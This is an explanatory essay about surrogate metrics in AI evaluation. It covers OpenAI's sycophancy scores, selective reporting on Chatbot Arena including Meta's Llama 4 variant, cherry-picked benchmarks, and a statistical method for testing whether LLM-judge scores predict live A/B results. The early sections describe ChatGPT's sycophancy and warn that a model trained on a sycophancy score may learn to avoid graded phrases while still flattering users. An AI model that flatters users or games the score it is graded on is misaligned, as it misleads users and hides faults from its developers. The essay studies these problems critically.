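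### What OpenAI changed

In May 2025 OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. Anthropic had already developed one in 2022. OpenAI also promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests looked good. Experts told Fortune (2025) that small fixes would bring only small improvements and that developers would have to change how they train models.

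OpenAI changed its training for GPT-5 by scoring replies for sycophancy and using the score as a reward signal, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On a fixed set of test messages, the main model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies were 69 per cent less common for free users and 75 per cent for paying users.

The sycophancy score is itself a surrogate, and OpenAI trained on it directly. A model could learn to avoid phrases that are graded as flattery while still agreeing with whatever the user believes. The measured fall in sycophancy in live conversations is reassuring because it shows that the improvement was not confined to the test messages. But if OpenAI graded the live replies the same way, both measurements would miss the same kinds of flattery. The card also does not state a score that would have led OpenAI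 to withhold the model.

In October 2025 OpenAI introduced tests for emotional reliance on ChatGPT. It had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reported 65 to 80 per cent fewer replies that fell short of its desired behaviour. But retention still mattered to OpenAI. The same month, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year.

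OpenAI's tests also conflicted before it released GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026. *GPT-5.6* (2026) describes long conversations in which a simulated user tries to draw out harmful replies about self-harm. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3 per cent with the previous model to 9.9 per cent with the new one, a statistically significant change. OpenAI released the model anyway, because it had seen no increase in undesirable replies in live tests. That is a better reason than it had in April 2025, when the live tests had measured mainly what users liked. The simulated conversations are also deliberately extreme. But a live test could easily miss an increase in a rare kind of reply, and OpenAI said it would keep investigating why the results differed.

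The August report has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released the following month, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance. Those tests count replies that break OpenAI's rules. A developer would have to follow real users over time to learn whether those users are better off.

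## Choosing which scores to publish: Chatbot Arena and model release reports

OpenAI judged new versions of ChatGPT partly by which replies its users preferred. Chatbot Arena, a website that university researchers launched in 2023, compares models from competing developers in a similar way. A visitor types a question, two unnamed models answer it, and the visitor votes for the better answer or declares a tie. By April 2025 the site had collected about 3 million votes, and developers and journalists followed its ranking closely.

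Votes are a surrogate for usefulness, and people may vote for an answer because it flatters them, as they may with ChatGPT's thumbs-up ratings. Chatbot Arena also allowed selective reporting. Singh, Nan and colleagues showed in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that a developer could test many versions of a model in private, and the public would see only the score of the one it released.

### How votes become a rating

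A model's share of wins would be a misleading rating, because it depends on which opponents the model happened to face. Chatbot Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that is also common in sport. It gives each AI model a rating, R, and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

Suppose that A has a rating of 1,300 and B a rating of 1,200. The exponent is −0.25, and 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, of their contests. With a lead of only 10 points, A should win 51.4 per cent of them.

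The site's software looks for the ratings that make the actual votes most probable. Two models need not have met. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76 per cent of the time. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, the ranking code that the site's operator has published, uses this method. (LMArena now calls itself Arena.)

A Chatbot Arena rating measures how well a model answers the questions that the site's visitors ask. Many visitors are software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations contained dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. The site also limits prompts to 12,000 characters, so a law firm that wants a model to summarise long contracts would learn little from the ranking.

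The questions also change over time. The share in languages other than English rose from 24 per cent in April 2023 to 44 per cent in January 2025. A model removed from the site keeps a rating based on the questions users asked while it was there. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although the operator listed only 47 as retired. In their simulation, removing one of four models while the mix of questions was changing altered the ranking of the other three.

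### Meta's 27 private variants

Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million contests between January 2024 and April 2025, covering models from 42 developers. The public records left out private tests, so the researchers also wrote a program that visited the site about 150 times a day from January to March 2025 and prompted the unnamed models for their identity. Answers from models with codenames such as "polus" and "deep-inertia" identified them as Llama, trained by Meta. The site discards votes when a model's answer reveals its identity, so these visits did not affect the ranking.

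The researchers counted 27 private variants from Meta in the period before it released Llama 4, along with 10 from Google and 7 from Amazon. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images. No academic laboratory had any. The counts are approximate because they rely on models' answers about who made them, which can be wrong. Some of the operator's own experimental models produced answers identifying them as ChatGPT, and the answers from 14 other models never named a developer. The timing may also have exaggerated Meta's lead, since its rivals may have done more private testing before their own launches.

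Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. They disclosed this and said they began the study after one of Cohere's models seemed to appear less often than its rivals.

Developers whose models appear more often also get more data. A developer that served its model from its own computers saw every question the site sent to it, while other developers could request only 20 per cent of the data on their models. In the researchers' sample, a single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34 per cent of a day's contests, while the maximum for Reka, a start-up, was 3.3 per cent. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together accounted for 29.7 per cent.

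Arena replied that open models made up 40.9 per cent of the leaderboard's data, and that the researchers had put the figure at about 9 per cent. The disagreement is mostly about definitions, because the lower figure covers only models with a fully open-source licence. Adding open-weight models brings it to 38.6 per cent.

The data is valuable partly because questions recur. Of the questions that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3 per cent came up again word for word in January. To find out how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model, taking 0, 30 or 70 per cent of the training examples from Arena conversations. An LLM judge then compared the three models' answers to ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from the site, with those of a Llama model of similar size. As the share of Arena data increased, the win rate rose from 23.5 per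 cent to 42.7 and then 49.9 per cent. Scores on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, did not improve.

Arena objected that people do not vote on ArenaHard, so the experiment does not show that a model would gain as much on the site. ArenaHard's results had agreed very closely with the site's ranking, but that comparison used models that other developers had trained in other ways. The agreement could easily weaken once a developer trains on Arena conversations, just as the statin evidence for cholesterol as a surrogate endpoint did not carry over to torcetrapib.

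### The best of several noisy scores

Private testing can raise a published score even if every variant is equally good. Suppose that a developer submits N copies of one model, each with the same true rating, μ. Each copy gets its own voters, so the measured ratings differ by chance:

measured rating = μ + σZ,

where σ is the size of the noise and Z is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the developer publishes only the highest rating, it will on average exceed the truth by

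σ × m(N),

where m(N) is the expected maximum of N such draws.

With one copy, m is 0, because chance is as likely to lower the rating as to raise it. With ten copies, the chance that every draw falls below some value x is Φ(x)¹⁰, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. This is one-half when x is 1.5, so about half the time the highest of the ten ratings is more than 1.5 standard deviations above the true rating. *Expected values of normal order statistics* lists the average of the highest draw as 1.54 for ten draws and 2.00 for 27.

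The noise depends on the number of votes. When two models are evenly matched, each vote is like a coin toss, and the standard error of the win share after n votes is 50/√n percentage points. Near an even match, each percentage point corresponds to about 6.95 rating points, so σ is about 347/√n. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum in the site's current policy, and 6.3 points after 3,000.

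| Identical copies tested | Expected maximum, m(N) | Average excess with 1,000 votes each | Average excess with 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points | 0 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 16.9 points | 9.8 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22.0 points | 12.7 points |

An advantage of 12.7 points would raise a model's chance of winning an even contest from 50 to 51.8 per cent, a difference too small for a visitor to notice. But scores on the leaderboard are close together, so a few points can move a model several places. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals overlapped and that the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer that can hide the lower score can use this noise to get a higher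 ranking.

The two sides disagree much less about the size of this effect than their exchange suggests. Arena simulated 50 identical copies with 3,000 votes each and found an excess of about 11 points. The calculation above gives 14. Singh and colleagues give 17.7 in an appendix because their approximation, √(2 ln N), is somewhat too high. Their more prominent estimate, a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 variants, came from a simulation in which the variants differed in quality.

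### Variants that really differ

*Feedback on Figure 7*, Arena's technical reply, objected that this simulation mixed up noise with real differences between models, and that helping a developer find its best model is "part of a benchmark's job". The objection is sound. Suppose that the true ratings of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points and that the noise has a standard deviation of 6.3 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21 points, and the highest will on average be 42 points above the family's mean. About 91 per cent of that gain (20²/21²) is real, so the developer has found a variant about 38 points better than average, and the published score overstates its quality by only about 4 points. With identical copies, the overstatement was 12.7 points and the real gain was zero.

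A real gain on Chatbot Arena is still only a gain in what its visitors like, and that may include flattery.

Access to testing also matters. Singh and colleagues tested two versions of the larger Aya Vision 32B that had both done well on Cohere's internal measures. They scored 1,059 and 1,097, and nine models ranked between them. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 3 times in 100, so part of it was probably real. A laboratory that could not test both versions might have released the weaker one, and the ranking would then have compared the version it guessed was better with its rivals' best versions.

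### The Llama 4 that people could not download

Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, and a version of one model, Llama 4 Maverick, took second place on Chatbot Arena. According to *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta*, Meta had "optimized" this version "for conversationality". Meta released a different version for download. This is similar to a drug company testing one formulation and selling another.

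Meta's announcement had called the tested model an experimental chat version, but readers could easily take the score as Maverick's. Meta said it experiments with many custom variants and denied training Llama 4 on test questions. The Arena's operator responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The operator publicly released more than 2,000 of the contests and added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it placed 32nd.

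More votes could not have corrected this error, because the developer tested a different model from the one it released, and extra votes would only have measured the wrong model more precisely. They do help when a developer publishes the luckiest of several scores, since later votes bring the rating back towards the truth.

Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said in an interview that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, as Branford and Kraft report in *The Benchmark Trap* (2026). If one variant scores 80 on coding and 60 on conversation, and another scores 60 and 80, a developer that picks the better score on each benchmark can publish 80 for both, although neither variant scores 80 on both. A company can do this without training on any test questions, so it is compatible with Meta's denial. But LeCun's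 remark does not identify the models or benchmarks, and Singh and colleagues never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so outsiders cannot tell how much the private tests helped.

### What Arena changed

Singh and colleagues called private testing an "unstated policy" that favoured a few large companies. Arena replied that its rules for unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could use them, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models in 2025. The accounts can be reconciled, because a small laboratory could have read the public rules and still missed the opportunity. In the same reply, Arena promised that a future version of the rules would state explicitly that every developer may test several variants.

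Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, addresses much of what went wrong with Llama 4. A developer that wants a leaderboard score before its model is generally available must confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, and it keeps a public list of retired models.

The same policy treats the score of any privately tested model as preliminary until enough people have voted on it after its release. These new votes reduce the bias. If the best of 27 identical copies starts with 3,000 votes and a score 12.7 points too high, and the operator pools old and new votes, the excess falls to 7.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to 3.2 after 9,000. A rating based only on the new votes would remove the bias immediately. But a launch attracts the most attention in its first days, when the score is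 least reliable.

Developers can still test several unreleased variants, see the results in private and withdraw any of them. But once the operator starts testing a model already on the market, it will not stop, and it publishes the score whatever it is.

Singh and colleagues wanted the operator to publish every score, including those of private variants, and to limit developers to perhaps three variants at a time. Arena defended its practice by saying it publishes a score only for the model a developer releases. This answer disappointed Willison, because the withheld scores would help people see how well a company builds models in general. As Singh and colleagues accept, developers have legitimate reasons for secrecy, since a published score could reveal a product before its launch. Publishing only the number of variants tested would mostly avoid this problem. A reader who knew that a score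 was the best of 27 could make the correction in the table above, much as a statistician corrects for the number of endpoints in a trial.

The Decoder quotes the operator as saying that optimising models for people's preferences is "a positive thing". According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena has also ranked models since July 2026 using reward models, which learn from past votes to predict which answers visitors would prefer. These predictions are in turn a surrogate for votes.

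### Benchmarks in release reports

Arena knows how many variants each developer has tested on its site, but when a developer publishes a report with a new model, nobody outside the company knows how many variants it tested for that report.

Developers have many benchmarks to choose from. *SLR-Eval* (2026) counted 26 coding benchmarks across 39 major model releases between October 2025 and October 2026. Suppose that a new model is exactly as good as its main rival on all 26, and that chance gives the measured difference on each a standard deviation of 2 points, which is realistic for a test with several hundred tasks. If the developer runs all 26 and publishes the five most favourable results, its model will lead on those five by an average of 2.7 points, even though every published score is accurate. The lead would be smaller if the same luck affected several benchmarks, but it could be larger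 if the models had different strengths, because the developer could choose the tests that suited its own model.

Custom limits developers' freedom to choose which scores to publish. Carro and colleagues found that developers usually justify a benchmark by its popularity, and a developer that leaves out a test all its rivals report may have to explain why. But many benchmarks are poorly defined. Branford and Kraft cite a review of 445 language-model benchmarks in which more than half had either a contested definition of what they measured or no definition.

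Popular tests can also all miss the same skill. Of the 26 coding benchmarks, 24 give the model a finished description of what to build and check only whether its code behaves as described. In real projects, deciding what to build is often the hardest part. SLR-Eval tested that skill by asking models to find and repair flaws in real design proposals, and the best of 23 systems scored 0.447 out of 1. Publishing all 26 scores would fix selective reporting but would not reveal this weakness.

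A developer can also help to create the benchmark it reports. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems built by Epoch AI, and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. The two organisations did not disclose the funding until the announcement, and they had only a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the problems. Readers need to know who paid for a benchmark to judge the result. Drug companies routinely pay for their own trials, and the funding does not show that OpenAI broke the agreement.

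### What a monitor of published scores can find

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that gathers published results into a single database, with about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 98.2 per cent of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a score. Where several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the tool's 5 per cent threshold in 51.9 per cent of cases.

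These differences are hard to explain because the records are incomplete. In 96.5 per cent of cases, the record lacked at least one setting that an outsider would need to repeat the test, such as the temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders had filled in 16.6 per cent of these settings and the developers none. The original reports may include some details that the database lacks, so reporting is probably somewhat more complete than these figures suggest.

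The tool also shows that a short claim can omit which problems a model was tested on. "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH" refers to one part of MATH-500, a smaller set of problems within the MATH family, so the figure is not directly comparable with another model's score on the full benchmark.

Evaluation Cards covers only published results. If a model has no score on a benchmark, the developer may never have run the test, or may have run it and withheld the result. Reporting standards such as STREAM, which ask developers to describe their published tests more fully, have the same limit.

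### Saturation or a bad result

Developers often have good reasons to drop a benchmark. The most common is probably saturation, when models score so highly that the test no longer separates them. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 79.2 per cent in December 2025 to 97 per cent in September 2026, according to *SLR-Eval*. OpenAI's audit had found about 16 per cent of the tasks faulty, so a score of 97 must include at least 13 points from tasks that OpenAI considered unsound. Customers would learn very little from a developer that still led with this figure. A benchmark can also become too expensive to run, or its answers can leak into training data.

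A developer that wanted to hide a poor score would also drop the benchmark. Suppose a developer's last two models scored 82 and 90 per cent on a reasoning test, and the report on its newest model leaves the test out. The report would be the same whether the new model scored 97 per cent and the developer saw no point in reporting it, or scored 86 per cent because training that improved its coding made its reasoning worse.

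A developer's explanation for omitting a benchmark, given after the results are known, does not show whether the developer was being selective. Almost any popular benchmark that is a year or two old has some faulty tasks, leaked answers and very high scores, so a developer with a bad result can truthfully cite any of these. If candid and selective developers are equally likely to drop an ageing benchmark and call it saturated, outsiders cannot use the omission to distinguish between them. If the developer had said beforehand that it would retire the test once a model passed 95 per cent, anyone could check whether one had.

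Outsiders can sometimes run the missing test themselves, which is an advantage over medicine, where repeating a trial means recruiting new patients. If outsiders tested the new model and got 86 per cent, customers would learn that it reasons less well than the old one, but not whether the developer had known. Outsiders also cannot repeat a test whose questions are private or test a variant that the developer never released, and they may get a different score because they used different settings.

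Readers can also check for selective reporting by comparing a developer's successive reports and asking why any benchmark was dropped. But this works only for benchmarks the developer has used before. The developer may have added a new benchmark because it is better than the old one, or because it gave the most flattering score of a dozen candidates.

Goldacre's team could count missing outcomes because the investigators had listed them before the trials began. Without such a list, a reader who sees ten good scores in a release report cannot tell whether the developer ran ten tests or forty.

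## Testing whether an AI evaluation predicts real outcomes

Even if a developer published every score of every variant, its customers would not know whether a higher score means a better result for users. A company that keeps changing its own AI product can find out by comparing the scores with what happened after earlier changes. In October 2026, Schultzberg, a data scientist at Spotify, described how to do this with the method cancer researchers use to test a surrogate across trials.

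The company with the customer-support agent might reword the agent's instructions, change how it searches the help pages, or replace the underlying model. Each change is comparable to one clinical trial, with one effect on the share of replies that the LLM judge passes and another on the share of customers whose problem stays solved. If the first effect has predicted the second well across enough past changes, the company can release or drop some later ones without an A/B test.

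### Why agreement with human graders is not enough

Developers usually check an LLM judge by comparing its grades with people's. Schultzberg's paper distinguishes four things people may mean when they call an evaluation valid.

| Kind of validity | What has to match |
|---|---|
| Output-level | The judge's grade and a person's grade for the same reply |
| Cross-system | The evaluation's ranking of different models and people's ranking of them |
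| Unit-level | Within one experiment, each user's score and that user's outcome |
| Trial-level | Across many changes, the effect on the evaluation and the effect on users |

A company can judge whether to skip an A/B test only from its evaluation's trial-level validity. An AI judge can agree with human graders on almost every reply even if customers care about something neither of them grades, such as response speed.

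It is easier for an evaluation to rank different systems correctly than to compare versions of the same system. *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?* (2025) found that an LLM judge ranked recommender systems in nearly the same order as people did (a Kendall's tau of 0.87, where 1 means an identical order). But developers are usually deciding whether to ship a small change to one system, and an evaluation that can tell good systems from bad ones may not detect the effect of that change.

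Unit-level validity is Prentice's criterion. A company can rarely check it, because the evaluation scores replies to stored tickets while the A/B test measures outcomes for live customers, so no customer has both a score and an outcome. Schultzberg also proves that meeting the criterion would not be enough. In the proof's example, a higher score helps users after half of the changes and harms them after the other half. The score accounts for the whole effect on users within each change, as the criterion requires, but a gain in the score does not predict whether the next change will help.

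Agreement between judges can reflect a shared opinion rather than accuracy. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, Dooskin (2026) showed LLM judges screenshots of two web pages from a real A/B test and asked them to predict which page had won. The study used 330 tests and measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.74 to 0.88 between judges with different models or prompts, but only about 0.2 between the judges and the real results. Fifteen human experts had a kappa of 0.53 with each other and picked winners no better than chance.

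Dooskin's company sells a tool built on such judges, which makes these mostly negative results more believable. The company had hoped that the judges would do better when they were unanimous. On 33 new tests where they all agreed, the judges picked the winner 75.8 per cent of the time, but always choosing the new page would have been right 93.9 per cent of the time. The sample is too small to settle whether unanimous judges do better, but it shows that a useless prediction can look impressive when most of the recorded tests have the same winner.

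### How noise hides a relationship

The effects in a company's records are noisy estimates because each evaluation uses a limited number of tickets and each A/B test a limited number of customers. Schultzberg illustrates this with invented figures for the support agent. The true effects on the evaluation have a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points), and measurement error adds 1. The true effects on solved problems have a variance of 0.09, and measurement error adds another 0.09. The R² between the two sets of true effects is 0.6.

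R² is the square of the covariance divided by the product of the two variances. If the two sets of errors are independent, they leave the covariance unchanged on average but increase both variances. The squared covariance here is 0.216, so

true R² = 0.216 / (4 × 0.09) = 0.6

observed R² = 0.216 / (5 × 0.18) = 0.24.

A company that analysed its raw records would conclude that the evaluation predicted real outcomes poorly, even though much of the problem was that its samples were too small.

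To correct for this, the company calculates the error variance of each estimate from the number of tickets or customers behind it, then subtracts the average error variance from the observed variance. Here 5 − 1 = 4 and 0.18 − 0.09 = 0.09, which brings R² back to 0.6. The correction is less exact on real samples. In simulations with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5 and as much noise as signal, the uncorrected R² averaged 0.13 and the corrected R² averaged 0.53, but a single corrected estimate was typically off by about 0.17.

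The errors in the two measures also have to be independent. Suppose the company asks the judge to grade the same live conversations that the A/B test counts. If one version happens to get easier tickets, both measures improve and the evaluation seems to predict the outcome. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the corrected estimate of R² was 0.98, when the true value was 0.6.

### Ship, kill or test

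The company can now predict how a new change will affect users. In the example, past changes raised the evaluation by 0.5 points on average and solved problems by 0.05 points. For a new change that raises the evaluation by x points,

predicted effect on solved problems = 0.05 + 0.093 × (x − 0.5).

The true effect varies around this prediction with a standard deviation of 0.22 points. When x is 2.94, the predicted effect is 0.28 points, or 1.28 standard deviations above zero, which leaves a 10 per cent chance that the change does nothing or does harm. An x of 2.94 is therefore the surrogate threshold effect for a company that accepts a 10 per cent risk. A similar calculation gives the value of x below which a change has at most a 10 per cent chance of helping.

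| Effect on the evaluation | Decision | Share of changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gain of at least 2.94 points | Ship | 14% |
| Anything in between | A/B test | 80% |
| Loss of at least 3.02 points | Kill | 6% |

The 10 per cent risk applies to a change at the threshold. Changes with larger gains are less risky, so only about 5 per cent of all shipped changes would fail to help. But even with an R² of 0.6, which many cancer surrogates do not reach, the company avoids only one A/B test in five. Halving the evaluation's standard error, from 1 point to 0.5, would lower the shipping threshold to 2.36 points. An R² of 0.3 would raise the threshold to 4.84 points, and fewer than 3 per cent of changes would clear it.

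The threshold also depends on how often changes help. Spotify's *Better Experiments with LLM Evals* reports that only about 12 per cent of the company's A/B tests end in shipping a positive result. If the average change in the example lowered solved problems by 0.1 points instead of raising them by 0.05, the shipping threshold would rise to about 4.6 points, and about 3.5 per cent of changes would reach it. Spotify recommends using offline evaluations to decide which changes deserve an A/B test. This is less risky than using them to decide what to ship, because wrongly dropping a change means missing an improvement, while wrongly shipping one makes the product worse.

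### A judge that treats the two versions differently

Grading more tickets reduces noise, but it does not correct for a judge that is stricter with one version than the other. In Schultzberg's example, the judge passes 90 per cent of the old version's good replies and wrongly passes 5 per cent of its bad ones. The new version writes in a slightly different style, and the judge passes only 87 per cent of its good replies. The table shows the results if the judge grades 10,000 replies from each version.

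| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Good replies | 6,300 | 6,500 |
| Good replies that the judge passes | 5,670 | 5,655 |
| Bad replies that the judge passes | 185 | 175 |
| All replies that the judge passes | 5,855 | 5,830 |

The new version is 2.0 points better, but the judge's grades show it as 0.25 points worse. A judge that was equally strict with both versions would have shown a gain of 1.7 points, which is smaller than the true gain but in the right direction. Grading more replies would only make the company more confident in the wrong answer. The usual check on a judge could easily miss this uneven strictness, because the judge grades about 91 per cent of replies correctly.

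One known cause is self-preference, a language model's tendency to rate its own writing more highly. The bias is therefore more likely to appear when a company replaces the agent's model than when it rewords the instructions. To detect it, people have to grade a sample of replies from both versions so that the company can calculate the judge's error rates for each. If the company knows only that the error rates differ by at most 3 points, the true effect behind that apparent loss could be anything from a 3.8-point loss to a 3.2-point gain.

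*Predictions as Surrogates* (Ji, Lei and Zrnic, 2026) describes a related way to combine a small set of human grades with a large set of machine grades. The human grades correct the bias in the machine grades, and in large samples the result is at least as precise as the human grades alone. Both remedies estimate how human graders would have graded every reply, so the company still needs its past A/B tests to learn whether the graders' approval predicts solved problems.

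### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on public data from Upworthy, a media site that randomly showed visitors different headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. He used one pair of headlines from each of 183 of the archive's 32,487 experiments, after excluding experiments with faulty randomisation or too few views. GPT-4o-mini rated every headline five times, on a scale from 0 to 100, for how clearly it told readers what they would get without withholding the main point to make them click.

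The corrected R² was 0.023, so the ratings explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the effect on clicks. Noise would have reduced the raw R² by only about a third, so it does not account for the low figure. To ship a headline at 10 per cent risk, the company would have needed a rating gain of 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. Every change therefore went to an A/B test, as the method should recommend when an evaluation predicts so little.

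This example illustrates the method but is weak evidence about offline evaluation in general. The judge rated clarity while the site counted clicks, and a headline that withholds the point may attract more clicks because it is unclear. The headlines also differed in ten kinds of feature, with only 9 to 27 experiments for each kind. R² was as high as 0.15 in some of these groups, but chance could explain all of these values.

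An AI judge may do better when asked a more relevant question. Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?* used the same archive and model, but asked the model to predict how often people would click. The effect estimated from the raw predictions was only 39 per cent of the real one. After a linear correction fitted to past experiments, the estimate was still off by 3.8 standard errors. More flexible machine-learning corrections brought it within sampling error of the real effect. But the study tested the average effect, which can be right even if the model is poor at predicting which headlines will get more clicks. Spotify's researchers also warn that nobody can check such a correction for a kind of change the company has never tested, which is where skipping the A/B test would be most useful.

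### Comparable changes, enough launches and normal effects

The hardest assumption to meet is that the next change will resemble past ones. For example, a company's prompt edits might lower both the evaluation score and the outcome by 3 points on average, while its model swaps raise both by 3 points. Within each group, the two effects are unrelated and each has a variance of 1. Pooling the groups gives an R² of 0.81, but only because the evaluation score differs between model swaps and prompt edits, which the company could already tell apart. The evaluation doesn't help it choose which prompt edit to ship. Schultzberg therefore advises companies to define the kinds of change before they look at the data, and never to pool them.

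The users also have to stay comparable. Margueritte, Krijthe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning plug-in surrogate endpoints for randomized experiments*, note that most tests of a surrogate rely on average effects, which can shift when the mix of people changes. A support agent's record with long-standing customers may be a poor predictor of its performance once the company starts selling to beginners.

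Analysing each kind of change separately leaves fewer past launches to learn from. Schultzberg simulated companies that each used their own past changes to set a threshold for shipping, with the aim that no more than 5 per cent of shipped changes would fail. The share of companies that exceeded that limit was 20 per cent with 100 past changes, 13 per cent with 200 and 6 per cent with 400. Few product teams can have run 400 A/B tests on prompt edits alone.

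The calculation also assumes that true effects follow a bell curve. In the simulations, moderate departures from that curve did little damage, but a hidden mixture of different types of change caused serious problems. When one change in five belonged to an unrecognised type with a weaker link to the outcome, the estimate of R² was nearly right (0.34, against a true 0.33), but 26 per cent of the shipped changes failed to help, above the company's limit of 10 per cent.

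Many companies run an A/B test only if a change already looks good offline, and this distorts their records. The tested changes cover a narrow range of offline effects, which sometimes vary less than the noise that the correction subtracts. In one of Schultzberg's examples, this makes an R² of 0.6 appear to be 1. A company can fix the distortion if it knows exactly how it screened its changes, but it may have no record of an informal screen.

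### What companies have found with live users

The most favourable report comes from the bank Nubank. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) compares ten versions of an agent that answers questions about card deliveries with the original. Versions that failed fewer offline checks scored higher when customers were asked, right after the conversation, whether they would recommend the service. The two best versions cut the failure rate by 20 to 25 points and raised the recommendation score by about 37 points.

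However, the versions differed greatly. The original could only search the help pages or hand the customer to a person, while later ones could track a delivery and send a new card. Almost any sensible evaluation would favour an agent that can replace a lost card, so the result is closer to evidence of cross-system validity than to a test of small changes. The bank had also used the evaluation to exclude unpromising versions, so nobody knows whether those would have done badly with customers.

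Microsoft's results for GitHub Copilot, which suggests edits while a programmer types, are less encouraging. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (Gong, Liggett and colleagues, 2026) compared five offline benchmarks with 20 live A/B tests from two phases of development. None of the associations shown in the paper was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Scores on one benchmark of common editing tasks were weakly correlated with accepted suggestions (rank correlations of 0.25 and 0.05 in the two phases) and more strongly correlated with dismissed ones (0.84 and 0.60). A model may have scored well on this benchmark partly by making more suggestions. Another measure, the number of cases in which the model suggested nothing, was associated with more retained code in the first phase and less in the second.

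The most promising benchmark used an LLM judge that could see how programmers had reacted to an earlier suggestion. Models that did well on it had fewer suggestions dismissed in both phases (−0.71 and −0.45). With only eight to ten A/B tests per phase, the study could easily have missed a real relationship, and the figures are not corrected for noise. Some improvements also came from changes that no test of the model's output could detect. Dismissals fell by 22 per cent when Gong and colleagues kept the same model but stopped the editor from showing ignored suggestions again in another form.

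*A/B Agent* (2026) reports a stronger link for a system that proposes ideas for a company's A/B tests. A separate language model scored the proposals, and its overall scores had a correlation of 0.67 with the live results (an R² of about 0.45). A successful proposal outscored an unsuccessful one 87 per cent of the time. These scores would help a company decide what to test first, but they leave more than half of the variation in live results unexplained. If the proposals were of several kinds, pooling them may also have made the correlation look stronger than it is within each kind.

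A single successful launch is much weaker evidence. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) tested short explanations, approved by an LLM judge, of why a Netflix member might like a title. In a five-week A/B test on tens of millions of members, the explanations increased viewing of unfamiliar titles by 0.2 per cent and sessions where members found something to play by 0.3 per cent. The paper rightly treats agreement between the judge and people as necessary but not sufficient. But the test compared explanations with no explanations, so it does not show that explanations the judge grades higher are more useful. As Margueritte and colleagues note, almost any measure that a treatment affects can be rescaled to match the treatment's average effect on one outcome.

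### How a rule in use hides its own failures

Once a company ships changes based on the evaluation alone, it stops collecting evidence of how those changes affect customers. In the support-agent example, A/B tests continue only for changes that shift the evaluation score by between −3.02 and +2.94 points. If large gains on the evaluation stop helping customers, perhaps because the staff have learned what the judge scores highly, the results of the remaining A/B tests will look much the same as before.

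Schultzberg simulated this with 150 proposed changes per period. From the seventh period on, any gain on the evaluation beyond 2 points made a change less useful to customers. The simulated company kept shipping about 19 changes per period, and 31 per cent of them failed to help, three times the accepted risk. A statistical alarm based only on the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in 1.7 per cent of simulated runs.

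The remedy is to run A/B tests on a random sample of the changes that would have shipped untested. The sample has to be random because staff might otherwise pick the changes they were surest of. When the company audited 40 per cent of these changes, the alarm went off in 96 per cent of runs, typically three or four periods after the trouble began, and harmful releases fell from 59 to 23 per run. A lower audit rate would also work, but more slowly.

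Audits need not delay a release, because the company can ship the change and keep a small group of users on the old version for comparison. In the example, the rule spares the company 20 A/B tests in every 100, but auditing 40 per cent of the 14 shipped changes adds back five or six. Regular approval of a cancer drug based on a surrogate endpoint does not require such a check.

### When the online outcome is itself a surrogate

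All of these calculations assume that the A/B test measures the real outcome, but the clicks or revenue it counts may also be poor proxies. Schultzberg warns in *When Proxy Metrics Break* that such metrics can backfire once a company uses them to decide what to build. An evaluation that perfectly predicted the A/B test of OpenAI's sycophantic update would only have helped the company release that flawed update sooner.

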